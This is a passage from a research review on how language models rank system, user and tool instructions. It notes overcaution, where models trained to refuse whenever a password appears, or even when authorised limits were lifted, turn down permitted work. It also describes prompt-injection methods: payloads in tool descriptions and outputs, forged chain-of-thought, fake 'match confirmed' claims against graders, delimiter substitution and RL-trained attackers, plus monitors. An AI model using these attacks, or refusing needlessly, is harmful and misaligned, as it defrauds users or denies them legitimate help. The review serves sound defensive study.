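The gains were uneven, though. Performance on conflicts between system and user messages rose from 84 to 95 percent, but performance on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86 percent. The share of prompt injections resisted rose from 44 to 100 percent on OpenAI's internal set, but only from 88 to 91 percent on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. Chat quality fell slightly, with the model's responses beating those of OpenAI's older o1 in 66 percent of comparisons, down from 71 percent.

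### The shortcut of refusing

A model can score well on tests like these without learning the ranking. If every training task that mentions a password penalizes the model for revealing it, the model can get full marks by learning to refuse whenever it sees a password. It would then refuse a user even if the developer had said the password wasn't secret.

To prevent this shortcut, Guo and colleagues included tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and refusing it counts as failure. They also trained a version of the model without these tasks, which shows what harm the shortcut does.

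| Score (percent, higher is better) | With the harmless tasks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Following the higher-ranked instruction | 94.1 | 95.7 |
| Avoiding needless refusals | 95.0 | 83.1 |
| Helpfulness in safety conversations | 77.3 | 61.3 |

A developer who looked only at the first row would choose the worse product. The remedy also works less broadly than the table suggests. On refusal tests similar to the training tasks, the fully trained model scored 100 percent, compared with 79 for GPT-5-Mini, but on a refusal test from another source it scored 90, compared with 91.

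Chen and colleagues found a different gap in the training data. They divide a task into goals, which specify what to do, and constraints, which limit how to do it. Existing training sets from OpenAI and Nvidia contained conflicts between two constraints or between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals. So the researchers generated 9,544 examples in which the system message and the user message each contain an instruction to process the other. For example, one system message contains an instruction to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user's message contains an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. If Tₛ and Tᵤ are the two operations and s and u the two messages, the right answer is Tₛ(u) and the wrong one is Tᵤ(s), both of which ordinary code can compute.

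Few real users would write such a request, but training on these examples carried over to realistic tasks. The score was performance under conflict as a percentage of performance without it, so a model that completes 80 percent of tasks normally and 60 percent under conflict scores 75. On four benchmarks, this score rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B-it, two small downloadable models. In one case, the original Qwen model tried to run an installation command from a repository's README when the user had only asked for an analysis. After training, it summarized the repository and asked before running anything.

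Chen and colleagues interpret the result as the model learning to treat the higher-ranked message as a function and the lower-ranked one as its input. This resembles the separation in a parameterized query, but a database engine enforces that separation, whereas training only makes it likely. The separation can also go too far. Some scores exceeded 100 percent because the model did better with a conflict than without one, so Chen and colleagues conclude that training also needs conflict-free examples.

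### How models score on fixed conflicts

*Control Illusion* (Geng et al., 2025) tested six leading models on simple conflicts, such as system and user messages that demanded different formats. The models didn't reliably favor the system message, and they tended to prefer certain kinds of constraint regardless of which role imposed them. Appeals to authority, expertise or majority opinion influenced them more than the role label did.

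Newer models do better, but they vary widely. McCauley and colleagues ran 32 model configurations through 2,323 conflicts, five times each, and overall scores ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 percent. On average, models followed the system message over the user 84.6 percent of the time, but followed the user over a tool result only 69.6 percent of the time. They completed more than 96 percent of comparable tasks that had no conflict, so few of the failures happened because the models couldn't do the task.

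A good score on one kind of conflict doesn't guarantee a good score on another. A reasoning version of Grok 4.20 scored 92.7 percent when system and user instructions conflicted, but 61.2 percent when user and tool instructions did. The second figure matters more for an assistant that reads email, because an attacker's text usually reaches it in the tool slot.

| Conflict between user and tool result: what the injected text tries to change | Average resistance (percent) |
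|---|---|
| What the model discloses | 80.3 |
| Which actions it takes | 77.7 |
| The target or details of an action | 76.7 |
| The facts it reports | 66.7 |
| Whether it does the user's task as asked | 66.6 |
| The language or format of its answer | 49.8 |

Models resisted the more dangerous requests better. One possible reason is that their developers trained them specifically against leaks and unauthorized actions, which McCauley and colleagues say they can't rule out. If so, the models have partly learned to recognize harmful requests and only partly learned not to take instructions from tool results. That would protect them against familiar attacks but leave them open to harmful requests that look routine. The third row is the closest to the invoice case, although the benchmark's injections contain instructions and the fraudulent email may contain only a false claim.

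Developers can improve these scores by adding a warning about tool results to the system message. A detailed warning raised average resistance from 63.4 to 76.2 percent, but the benefit depended on the model. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0 to 88.9 percent, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite rose only from 31.6 to 35.2 percent. A warning that works well for one model may therefore barely help another.

McCauley and colleagues checked 10,000 responses that had resisted an injection, leaving out tasks they couldn't judge from the final answer. About 96 percent had fully or substantially completed the user's task, so refusing everything doesn't explain the good scores.

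Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every injection in the tool conflicts, over roughly 9,100 trials. The trials came from 28 families of templates, written before the test and presented in four ways, and the model handled these extremely well. If the trials had been independent samples of all possible attacks, its true failure rate would probably be below 0.03 percent, but the result does not support that bound for other kinds of attack.

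### When the attacker can adapt

A fixed test estimates the average success rate of the attacks that the testers wrote, while a real attacker looks for a single attack that is likely to succeed. The average can be close to zero even when some attack succeeds almost every time.

Suppose that one in 10,000 possible wordings of an attack always works and the others never do. A test of 1,000 random wordings has about a 90 percent chance of finding none that work, which gives a measured success rate of zero. An attacker who tries 10,000 has about a 63 percent chance of finding one, and can then use it against every customer who runs the same model. Real attackers also learn from each response which changes bring them closer, rather than searching at random.

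Published defenses have failed in this way. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

Guo and colleagues also tested their own model against adaptive attackers. They recruited 127 remote workers with varied education and expertise, let them refine their attacks, and offered a bounty, usually $510, shared among those who broke a given task on a given system. The workers succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7 percent against the trained version. The training helped, since the workers succeeded less often despite making more attempts. The same trained model had resisted every attack in OpenAI's internal injection set. The tasks differed, so the two results aren't directly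 comparable, but the perfect score on a fixed set of attacks didn't show that the model would resist determined people.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model against a frozen copy of the defended model. The attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing during training. An attacker with enough computing power could do the same against any model it can query freely.

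Fixed tests can also make a useful safeguard look worthless. Guo and colleagues added a monitor, a second copy of the model that checks each response for violations of the hierarchy. On fixed attacks, such additions made the trained model little or no more robust, and they made it less capable. Against the human attackers, the monitor cut the attack success rate from 11.7 to 7.1 percent, and it slowed the trained attacker considerably.

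New models arrive faster than independent tests of them. The newest models in McCauley and colleagues' benchmark are GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists GPT-6.2 Astra as available in OpenAI's API from November 17, 2026. Buyers of the latest models therefore depend heavily on developers' system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. An injection success rate in a system card means little without the number of attempts behind it. Attacks on Guo and colleagues' trained model succeeded in 0.4 percent of attempts but 11.7 percent of tasks, with an average of 52 attempts per task. A system card that reported only the per-attempt rate would make the model look almost 30 times safer than one that reported only the per-task rate.

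## How much a text's slot changes what models do

Moving the same text to another slot can change how often a model acts on it by more than 40 percentage points, and not always in the direction the instruction hierarchy prescribes. Most benchmarks of the hierarchy give a model two conflicting texts and record which one it follows. Several recent studies come closer to measuring positional trust by moving the same text between slots.

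### The same attack in a user message and a tool

In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) wrote 98 attacks and tested each one on 10 downloadable models, delivering the same malicious text both through a tool and in a user message. A typical attack is an instruction to read a file containing the user's private login key, with an invented reason for doing so. An attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool with the inputs the attacker wanted.

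The text was in a tool's description in 50 of the cases and in a tool's output in 24. The other 24 used one tool's description to change how the model used a second tool. About three quarters of the attacks therefore used descriptions, which a tool's maintainer can write but the sender of an email can't.

The study's main score for a model is

S = A(tool) − A(user),

where A(tool) is the attack success rate through the tool and A(user) is the rate in a user message when the model has the same tools available. A negative score means that the model discounts text from tools, as the hierarchy says it should. The score is about +10.5 points for GPT-OSS 120B (47.3 − 36.7) and −48.0 for Gemma 3 27B (25.2 − 73.1), with small differences from rounding.

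| Model | Attack through a tool (percent) | User message, no tools | User message, same tools | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47.3 | 12.2 | 36.7 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 41.5 | 16.0 | 83.7 | −42.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.2 | 62.2 | 73.1 | −48.0 |

The results for Qwen3 Next show why the tools have to be the same. Without tools, the model complied with only 16 percent of the attacks in user messages, so comparing against that figure would suggest that it trusted tools more than users. With tools, it complied with 83.7 percent, so the first figure was low because the model lacked tools, not because it distrusted the user. Syed and Yasaei also gave the models the same tools without any attack, and no model made the malicious calls.

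The researchers call a model "agent-native" if its developer presents tool use as a main goal of its training. The five agent-native models averaged −11.6, and the five general models averaged −35.8. One explanation is that training a model to use tools also teaches it to follow instructions in tool descriptions. But the groups overlap, since Qwen3 Next is agent-native and has the second-lowest score overall. GPT-OSS 120B is the only model whose score is clearly above zero.

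### Tool descriptions and tool outputs

The agent-native models complied with 53.3 percent of the attacks in tool descriptions but only 6.7 percent of those in tool outputs. For general models, the figures were 46.0 and 16.7 percent. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data.

This comparison overstates the effect of the slot because the two sets of attacks were not equally strong. For each set, the success rate of the same attacks in a user message is the success rate through the tool minus the set's average score.

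| Models | Where the tool version put the attack | Success there (percent) | Success in a user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-native | Description | 53.3 | about 60 |
| Agent-native | Output | 6.7 | about 26 |
| General | Description | 46.0 | about 90 |
| General | Output | 16.7 | about 43 |

Attacks written for tool outputs worked less than half as often as those written for descriptions, even when both came from the user, so a fairer measure is the share of its success an attack keeps outside the user message. In agent-native models, attacks kept almost 90% of their success in a description and about 25% in an output. In general models, they kept about 50% in a description and just under 40% in an output. The difference between descriptions and outputs is therefore large in agent-native models and modest in general models.

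Syed and Yasaei also looked for the effect inside two of the models with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. They copied the activations at the last token of a prompt containing an attack into a harmless version of the prompt, and then did the reverse. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, copying at layers 48 and 64 moved the output toward the source run's output, while copying at layer 32 had no clear effect.

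Llama's first token differed between the two versions of the prompt in only six of 50 cases. The patch switched the harmless run to the attack's token in five of these six, and the reverse patch restored the harmless token in all six. In GPT-OSS 120B, the effect grew steadily with depth. These results help locate where the model has computed its response to an attack. They don't explain why a slot matters, because the patches swapped an attack for harmless text rather than one slot for another.

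The behavioral results have limits too. The attacks were fixed, in English and confined to a single exchange, and the models had no system message in the main comparison. On an outside benchmark with more realistic tools, attacks succeeded 2 to 21 percent of the time, versus 16 to 73 percent for the study's own attacks on descriptions. The two tests ranked the models similarly but far from identically (a correlation of 0.62), so the scores are better for comparing models than for estimating risk in a real product.

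### System messages don't always come first

One of Syed and Yasaei's extra conditions put the attack in the system message, where it succeeded 49.7 percent of the time in agent-native models and 56.5 percent in general ones. It succeeded less often through a tool and more often in a user message with tools available (52.5 and 77.7 percent). A strict hierarchy would rank the system message highest. However, the system message comes earlier in the context than the user message, so order could explain the difference.

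Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested the effects of order, role and a written label separately. They gave 14 downloadable models conflicting instructions, such as different ways to capitalize field names, and kept the words the same throughout. Most of the models ran both with and without reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations and almost 1.9 million responses. Among responses that followed one of the conflicting instructions, 72 to 95 percent followed the first when both were in one message. Putting the same instructions in separate messages with the same role lowered this to 23 to 63 percent.

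To test the system role, the researchers put a line labeled as the operator's policy at the start of the conversation, in either the system message or a user message. In tasks that required calling a tool or writing a file, the policy prevailed less often when it was in the system message than when it was in a user message. This was true in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points.

The drop may come from the policy's position relative to the tool definitions rather than from the role itself. The chat formats write those definitions into the system message, so a policy in that message sits beside them, while a policy in a user message comes after them. None of the configurations showed the drop in formatting tasks, where the model had no tools to choose from.

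The role did affect gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained to rank developer messages above user messages. When the policy came last, gpt-oss followed it in about 88 percent of conflicts if it was in the developer message, and in 54 to 63 percent if the same labeled text was in a user message. When the policy came first, gpt-oss-120b followed it in 76 percent of conflicts, while a Qwen model of similar size did so in 35 to 37 percent. Training probably explains part of this difference, but the two families also use different chat formats. The instructions were mostly single lines written for the test, and the results may not hold for closed models.

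Other studies also find that the best slot for an instruction depends on the model. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that moving an identical block of rules from the system message to a user message raised Claude Haiku's compliance by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7, with no clear change for Claude Sonnet 5. Developers can also put instructions in the descriptions of the fields that a model has to fill in, and *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) finds that models differ substantially in how much weight they give these instructions.

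### The same identity in system and user text

A slot can also affect an answer when nothing in the context conflicts. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models the user's demographic group, in either the system message or a user message. They asked the models to describe each of 50 groups to users from each of those groups. For every group described, they took the difference between the most and least negative description across audiences, then averaged these differences.

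The average was higher for five of the six models when the identity was in the system message. The gap was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, and almost zero for GPT-4o-mini. When the system message identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who often lack courage and conviction. When the user claimed the same identity, the model described centrists neutrally, as people who draw on both liberal and conservative ideas.

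But the two versions were worded differently. The user message said only "I am" followed by the identity. The system message also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". A model that followed this extra instruction would give more partisan answers wherever the instruction appeared, so the study can't show how much of the gap came from the slot.

The same problem affects the study's second experiment, in which models ranked cases in 40 scenarios, such as patients waiting for an organ transplant. In five of six models, identifying the user in the system message moved the rankings further from those made without an identity than identifying them in the user message did. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The result is still a practical reason to check the system message, since users usually can't see what a developer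 has written about them there.

### When the lowest slot makes attacks stronger

Many companies use language models to grade other models' answers or to filter spam. The text they judge may contain an attack, so a developer might put it in the slot with the least authority. Gros and Gleave (2026) tested this idea at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*. Their software wrote a fake tool call into the context, as if the grading model had requested the answer, and returned the answer as the tool's result.

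The researchers tested seven models on three tasks: marking a math answer right or wrong, rating an answer from 1 to 10, and choosing the better of two answers. Three other models searched for attacks, each for a single text that would earn a good grade on every question. Each search ran for seven rounds, and the researchers tested its best attack on 60 new questions. They repeated the search 18 times for every combination of model, task and layout, so that each layout faced roughly the same attack effort.

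Putting the untrusted answer in a tool result raised the attack success rate in 29 of 60 comparisons and lowered it in one. The other 30 were inconclusive. If the slot made no difference, 95 percent confidence intervals would exclude zero in about three of 60 comparisons, so chance could explain the one decrease but not the 29 increases. This calculation is rough because the comparisons share some data.

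The effect was clearest for math answers, where 17 of 21 comparisons got worse. The table gives the average attack success rate for four of the models on that task, with the grading instructions in the system message.

| Model | Answer in user message (percent) | Answer in tool result | User message, with warning | Tool result, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43 | 60 | 2 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57 | 91 | 52 | 85 |
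| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 91 | 36 | 28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 | 53 | 34 | 15 |

Gros and Gleave call this pattern an inversion of the instruction hierarchy, because text has more influence in a slot with less authority. The wording of the successful attacks suggests a reason. They typically repeated the desired verdict and either claimed official authority or said that an earlier check had confirmed the answer, with phrases such as "match confirmed". Gros and Gleave guess that models learn during training to treat tools as a source of truth, since a search result or a program's output is usually more reliable than a user's claim or the model's memory. A false report of a successful check would then be more convincing in a tool result.

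This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by changing the training. It would also mean that some of the attacks don't strictly violate the hierarchy. OpenAI's models should treat tool results as information, and a grader that accepts a false "match confirmed" may be doing that. Following an instruction to output a verdict is a clearer violation. The success rates combine both kinds of attack.

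The warnings told the model that the answer should not be trusted and might try to manipulate the verdict. For GPT-5.4, a warning almost eliminated successful attacks in the user message but had no effect on those in the tool result. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reduced successful attacks in both places. Across all tasks and models, warnings clearly reduced successful attacks in seven of 42 comparisons and increased them in three. A developer therefore can't assume that a warning will make up for a badly chosen slot.

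Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, which may make attacks less effective. When the researchers replayed the math attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with medium reasoning, the success rate in the tool slot fell from 97 to 27 percent. The attackers had not adapted their attacks to the reasoning version, so a new search might have found stronger ones. The study also covers only grading and attacks that use the same text for every question. When the models compared two answers, the success rate was mostly below 10 percent outside the tool slot, so the choice of task can matter as much as the layout.

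### Claims that a source is verified

If models find tool results convincing because they look like good evidence, then words that make a claim look like good evidence should have a similar effect. Kumar and Chopra tested this by adding a note to trivia questions, saying that "the verified source" gave a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note changed 45 to 88 percent of the answers that had been correct without it. In the eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, it changed 0.6 percent. Weaker wording, such as a hedged suggestion, changed fewer answers in all five models tested with it.

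The verified-source note usually had more influence than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. GPT-5.4's rate of wrong answers rose by 34.5 points with the note and fell by 3.1 with the expert user. Grok 4.20's rose by 79.6 points with the note and 0.8 with the user. The difference was small in some other models, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both. Training a model not to flatter users may therefore leave it just as likely to accept a source's claim to be verified.

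Kumar and Chopra found further evidence for this in the activations of three downloadable models. They identified one pattern associated with the verified source and another associated with the expert user, then removed each in turn. The two patterns were very similar overall, but removing the source pattern reduced agreement with the false source by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user pattern reduced it by at most 11.

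These experiments mainly compare wording and attribution rather than slots. The tests also ended when the model answered a trivia question, so they don't show how often an agent would act on a false belief.

### Different rankings for obedience and belief

Moving a text into a tool result usually changes both its slot and its apparent evidence, because a tool result looks like the outcome of a lookup. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) separated the two in four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The study took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and gave it a wrong answer, either as real output from a lookup tool or in a user's report that the tool had returned it. The real output was among the most persuasive sources in the study, but the user's report changed most models' answers nearly as often. Most of the effect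 therefore came from the apparent lookup, and only part from the slot.

A smaller experiment found a similar effect. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the color code of an invented item and allowed it to abstain. The model adopted a false code in 14 of 24 trials when the code appeared in a tool result, and in none of 22 when it appeared in an earlier assistant message. When the experiment was repeated, the model adopted the false code in 7 of 24 and none of 24 trials, respectively.

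Bronder then announced in advance that the model would receive two records and put both in the final user turn, one as a tool result and one as ordinary text. The model adopted the false code from the tool result in 57 of 60 trials and from the ordinary text in all 60, so the code did not have to be in a tool result for the model to adopt it. The study covers one model and one artificial task, in which nothing contradicted the false code, so the model had little reason to doubt it.

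These studies suggest that a slot's influence depends on whether the text in it gives an instruction or makes a factual claim. For instructions, user and system messages usually have the most influence, and which of the two ranks higher depends on the model and the task. Tool descriptions generally come next and tool outputs last. For factual claims, a tool output can have more influence than a user message, largely because it looks like evidence. No study here measured both rankings with matched sentences in the same models. A direct test could place "Pay account 123" and "The supplier's account is 123" in a user message and in a tool output, then compare how much the change of slot affects each sentence's influence.

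In the invoice case, putting the email in the tool slot would probably weaken an order to pay the new account. It could do much less against a sentence that only states the account number, and might even make that sentence more convincing. Making the model more skeptical in general also has a drawback, because an assistant that resisted every new account number would refuse to pay a supplier that really had changed banks. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. But it also adopted answers from sources described as trustworthy only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5, even though half of the suggested answers corrected the model's own mistakes.

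## How models recognize roles internally

A model that obeys a hidden command in a web page may have represented the command as something the user wrote, or it may have correctly represented it as tool output and obeyed it anyway. The model's action is the same in both cases, so comparing outputs alone can't distinguish them. Ye and colleagues looked for the difference in models' activations before the models began to respond.

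### Role probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model unchanged. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of numbers, h. The probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each role, zᵣ = wᵣ · h + bᵣ, and converts the sums into probabilities:

P(role r | h) = exp(zᵣ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness". Systemness, Toolness and CoTness are the equivalents for system text, tool text and the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before answering.

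To train such a probe, the researchers took 250 passages of general text per model, each 1,024 tokens long, and wrapped every passage in the labels of five roles in turn. The words were the same under each label, so the probe could only learn how the label itself changed the activations. In ordinary conversations, text under the user label tends to consist of questions, so a probe could score well by recognizing questions and learn nothing about the label. The researchers also left out the label tokens and added filler text so that a passage's distance from the start did not indicate its role.

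They then tested the probes on real conversations, which the probes had not been trained on. In a correctly labeled conversation about growing tomatoes, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning averaged 85 percent CoTness, compared with 3 percent for the user's text and 5 percent for the model's answers.

### Style outweighs the label

When the researchers removed every label from the tomato conversation, the reasoning still averaged 83 percent CoTness. When they put the whole conversation under the user label, the reasoning averaged 85 percent CoTness and only 2 percent Userness. The probe had learned from labels alone, yet it responded to how the text was written. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "labeled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way, and that style outweighs the label when the two conflict. They use the term role confusion for this effect, in which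 text that imitates a role gains that role's authority.

They repeated the test on four models with user messages from 200 conversations, first under the user label and then under the tool label.

| Model | Userness under user label (percent) | Userness under tool label | Toolness under tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
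| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

The label lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points. If the label determined the reading, Userness would be near zero in the third column.

The researchers also tested whether imitation helps an attack by adding forged reasoning, written in the target model's style, to harmful requests in user messages. In gpt-oss-20b, the forgeries averaged 79 percent CoTness, compared with 68 percent for the model's genuine reasoning. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models did not evaluate the argument as they would one from an untrusted source. When another model rewrote the forgeries in plainer language but kept the argument, CoTness fell to 29 percent. Across the models tested, the attack success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

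### From role confusion to attack success

Ye and colleagues then tested their ordinary injection, the hidden command to upload a file of secrets. They always placed the same command in a tool result but varied the text around it in 212 ways, some of which stated that the command came from the user. In 1,000 attempts against gpt-oss-20b, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70 percent in the group with the highest.

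Userness still predicted whether an attack succeeded when the researchers controlled for the role named in the surrounding text. In their regression, a 10-point rise in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, which would raise a 20 percent chance of success to about 31 percent.

This is good evidence that role confusion and successful attacks are correlated, but it doesn't fully establish that one causes the other. The experiments changed the text, not the role representation, and a framing that raises Userness may also make a command seem more official. All four models were downloadable and had about 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the upload test covered only one. A linear probe can also miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly.

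An outside test, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), found a similar but weaker pattern in the newer models Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. It adapted the probes to measure Systemness instead of Userness. The probe ranked a random successful attack above a random harmless input 82 percent of the time for Qwen and 80 percent for Gemma (chance is 50 percent). Role confusion is therefore a useful warning sign, but a competing method that measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the trusted instruction did better, scoring 95 and 89 percent.

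### Why labels matter on average

These results seem to conflict with behavioral studies, in which moving an attack from a user message to a tool can lower its success rate by more than 40 points. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) also found that models handled hints about a user's preferences differently in tool results than in user messages. In 14 of 15 models, the writing style of the hint did not explain the difference.

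A small change in a probe's reading can accompany a large change in behavior. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, relabeling a passage barely moved a model's final-layer representation (a cosine distance of about 0.02, where 0 means the same direction). A linear probe on that representation could not predict whether the model would correct an error, even though relabeling affects whether models point errors out. The label may influence behavior through information the probe doesn't detect.

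Behavioral studies also usually report an average over a fixed set of texts, which is a poor measure of the worst case. If the tool label cut the average success rate of a set of attacks from 50 to 15 percent, one wording in 20 might still succeed 70 percent of the time. The average is more useful for estimating the risk of accidents, such as a stray instruction in a harmless document, because nobody has chosen the wording to get past the model.

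In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that a benchmark's fixed injections never succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B. They then used reinforcement learning to train another model to write injections, and the best attacker succeeded 97 percent of the time. Both kinds of injection appeared in tool results, so they had the same label.

### Recognizing a role or remembering an attack

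A model can also resist an injection without recognizing the injected text's role, if it has learned to refuse certain requests wherever they appear. Ye and colleagues call this attack memorization and distinguish it from role perception, in which the model ignores a command because it recognizes the command as tool output. Role perception should work against attacks with new wording, which memorization may not stop.

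Researchers can separate the two by putting the suspicious words in a slot where the model should obey them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, using a version of GPT-3.5 they had fine-tuned on data modeled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. System messages set limits, such as a ban on specific investment advice. The researchers then added a sentence canceling the limits, either to the user's message, where it has no authority, or to the system message, where it does.

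| Model | Refusals with the sentence in the user message (percent) | Refusals with it in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100 | 74 |
| After fine-tuning | 99.8 | 99.2 |

The fine-tuned model had become less sensitive to roles, despite looking excellent in the first column. The second column shows that it refused almost regardless of who canceled the limits.

Ye and colleagues argue that current defenses generally depend on memorizing attacks. The high success rates of adaptive attacks fit this view, as does the finding that models resist dangerous injections better than harmless ones. But the evidence for the newest commercial models is indirect, because outsiders can't inspect their activations. These models could also rely on both some real sensitivity to roles and some memory of attacks.

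Memorization also leads to needless refusals. A model that recognized roles better could treat an upload request as suspicious only when it came from a tool result.

### Positional shortcuts

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to identify roles by the wrong clue. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the system message set a task and the user message supplied the data. They left attacks out of the training set so that the models could not pass the later attack tests by memorizing attacks.

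The Llama model first learned to associate roles with kinds of task. It followed a user's instruction to check grammar because similar tasks had appeared in system messages during training. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its answers hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its resistance to one set of system message extraction attacks from 33 to 96 percent.

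The retrained model relied on distance from the start of the context. On one test attack, its accuracy was 100 percent when the main instruction came first, but below 50 percent when a short general instruction came before it. Adding meaningless filler tokens also weakened the model's resistance, as did changing only the position IDs, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence.

Ye and colleagues found a similar shortcut when they probed gpt-oss-20b, a model they had not trained. They removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly labeled system message 100 tokens in. The system message averaged 5 percent Systemness, while unlabeled text at the very beginning approached 100 percent. Systemness fell with distance from the start, whatever the label. Developers train models to handle system messages in different ways, so other models may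 not share this pattern.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to mark the change of role with a gap of d between the position IDs of the system and user text. If the last system token is at position k, the first user token is at k + 1 + d. With k = 40 and d = 512, the user's text starts at position 553. The order within each message stays the same, and the model learns during fine-tuning to treat the gap as a boundary. An attacker who can only write text can't change the position IDs, because the software that runs the model assigns them.

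With the original training data, the gap raised resistance to the extraction attacks from 33 to 62 percent for Llama and from 70 to 92 percent for Gemma. Resistance to hijacking attacks rose less, from 33 to 37 percent for Llama and from 37 to 50 percent for Gemma. In a later comparison, the gap reduced Llama's accuracy on harmless inputs from 98 percent to 96 or 97. The method is straightforward to apply when a single block of data follows a single block of instructions. An agent's context alternates between user messages and tool results, so it would need a more complicated scheme.

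### Recognizing a conflict but failing to act on it

Better role perception would not prevent every failure. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) divides the handling of conflicting instructions into three stages: identifying the relevant instructions, deciding which one takes priority, and producing a response that follows the decision. It uses the written reasoning of three models to find the first stage that went wrong, though this reasoning may not fully record the computation.

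The stage at which a model failed depended on the model, the task and the length of the conversation. When two formatting instructions were close together, Qwen3.6 usually noticed both but chose the wrong one. As the number of harmless exchanges between them rose to eight, it overlooked the system instruction more often. On safety tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mostly at the last stage. In one safety test, the system message forbade revealing an access code and the user asked for the instructions rewritten as pseudocode. The ban appeared in the model's reasoning, but its answer included the code.

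In another test, the system message told Gemma 4 to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. Compliance fell from 61.7 percent when one exchange separated the two instructions to zero when eight did. Yet the same model was almost always right when the researchers asked it directly whether the instructions conflicted. They used this ability to build monitors that check the context or the draft answer. On GPT-5.3, monitoring cut failures by up to 86 percent against fixed attacks but by 45 percent against adaptive ones.

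Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found a related gap inside a small Qwen model. They wrote prompts in which the same command was either a request to carry out or part of a note to summarize. A probe could distinguish the two uses even when quotation marks pointed to the wrong answer. The researchers then edited the activations along the direction that separated instructions from data. At layers 8 to 16, the edit never changed which tool the model chose, but at layers 18 to 22 it changed 82 to 98 percent of the choices. A probe can therefore find role information at a depth where changing it has no effect on the model's action. This is a reason to test a representation with direct edits as well as probes before concluding that it controls behavior.

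### Building the label into the model

Several defenses give the model a stronger signal of which text is data. *StruQ* (2024) separates the prompt from the data with reserved delimiters. A filter in the harness removes these delimiters from outside text, and fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions only in the prompt section. StruQ doesn't change the model's architecture, so the separation depends on what the model has learned about the delimiters. Its developers designed attacks that faked the end of the data, including nine variants with slightly altered delimiters, and StruQ stopped all of them.

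Later attackers had more success. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) replaced the forbidden delimiters with the tokens whose embeddings were closest to them. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token before the first layer. The substitution raised an automated attack's score on one benchmark by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) used full access to the models' weights to break StruQ on 10 of 12 examples with Mistral and 8 of 17 with Llama-3.

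*Instructional Segment Embedding* (ISE, 2024) adds a learned vector for each token's role to the token's embedding, so the model's input for a token x with role r is E[x] + S[r] instead of E[x]. An email returned by a tool would still carry the tool vector on every token, even if it imitated the user's style.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) instead rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees. It splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair (a, b) into (−b, a). This adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to learn to read rotated text. The table compares both methods with using delimiters alone, averaged over six models. The training data for all three versions contained ordinary tasks and no attacks.

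| Test of indirect injection | Attack success with delimiters (percent) | With ISE | With ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| StruQ's tests, familiar data | 46 | 46 | 28 |
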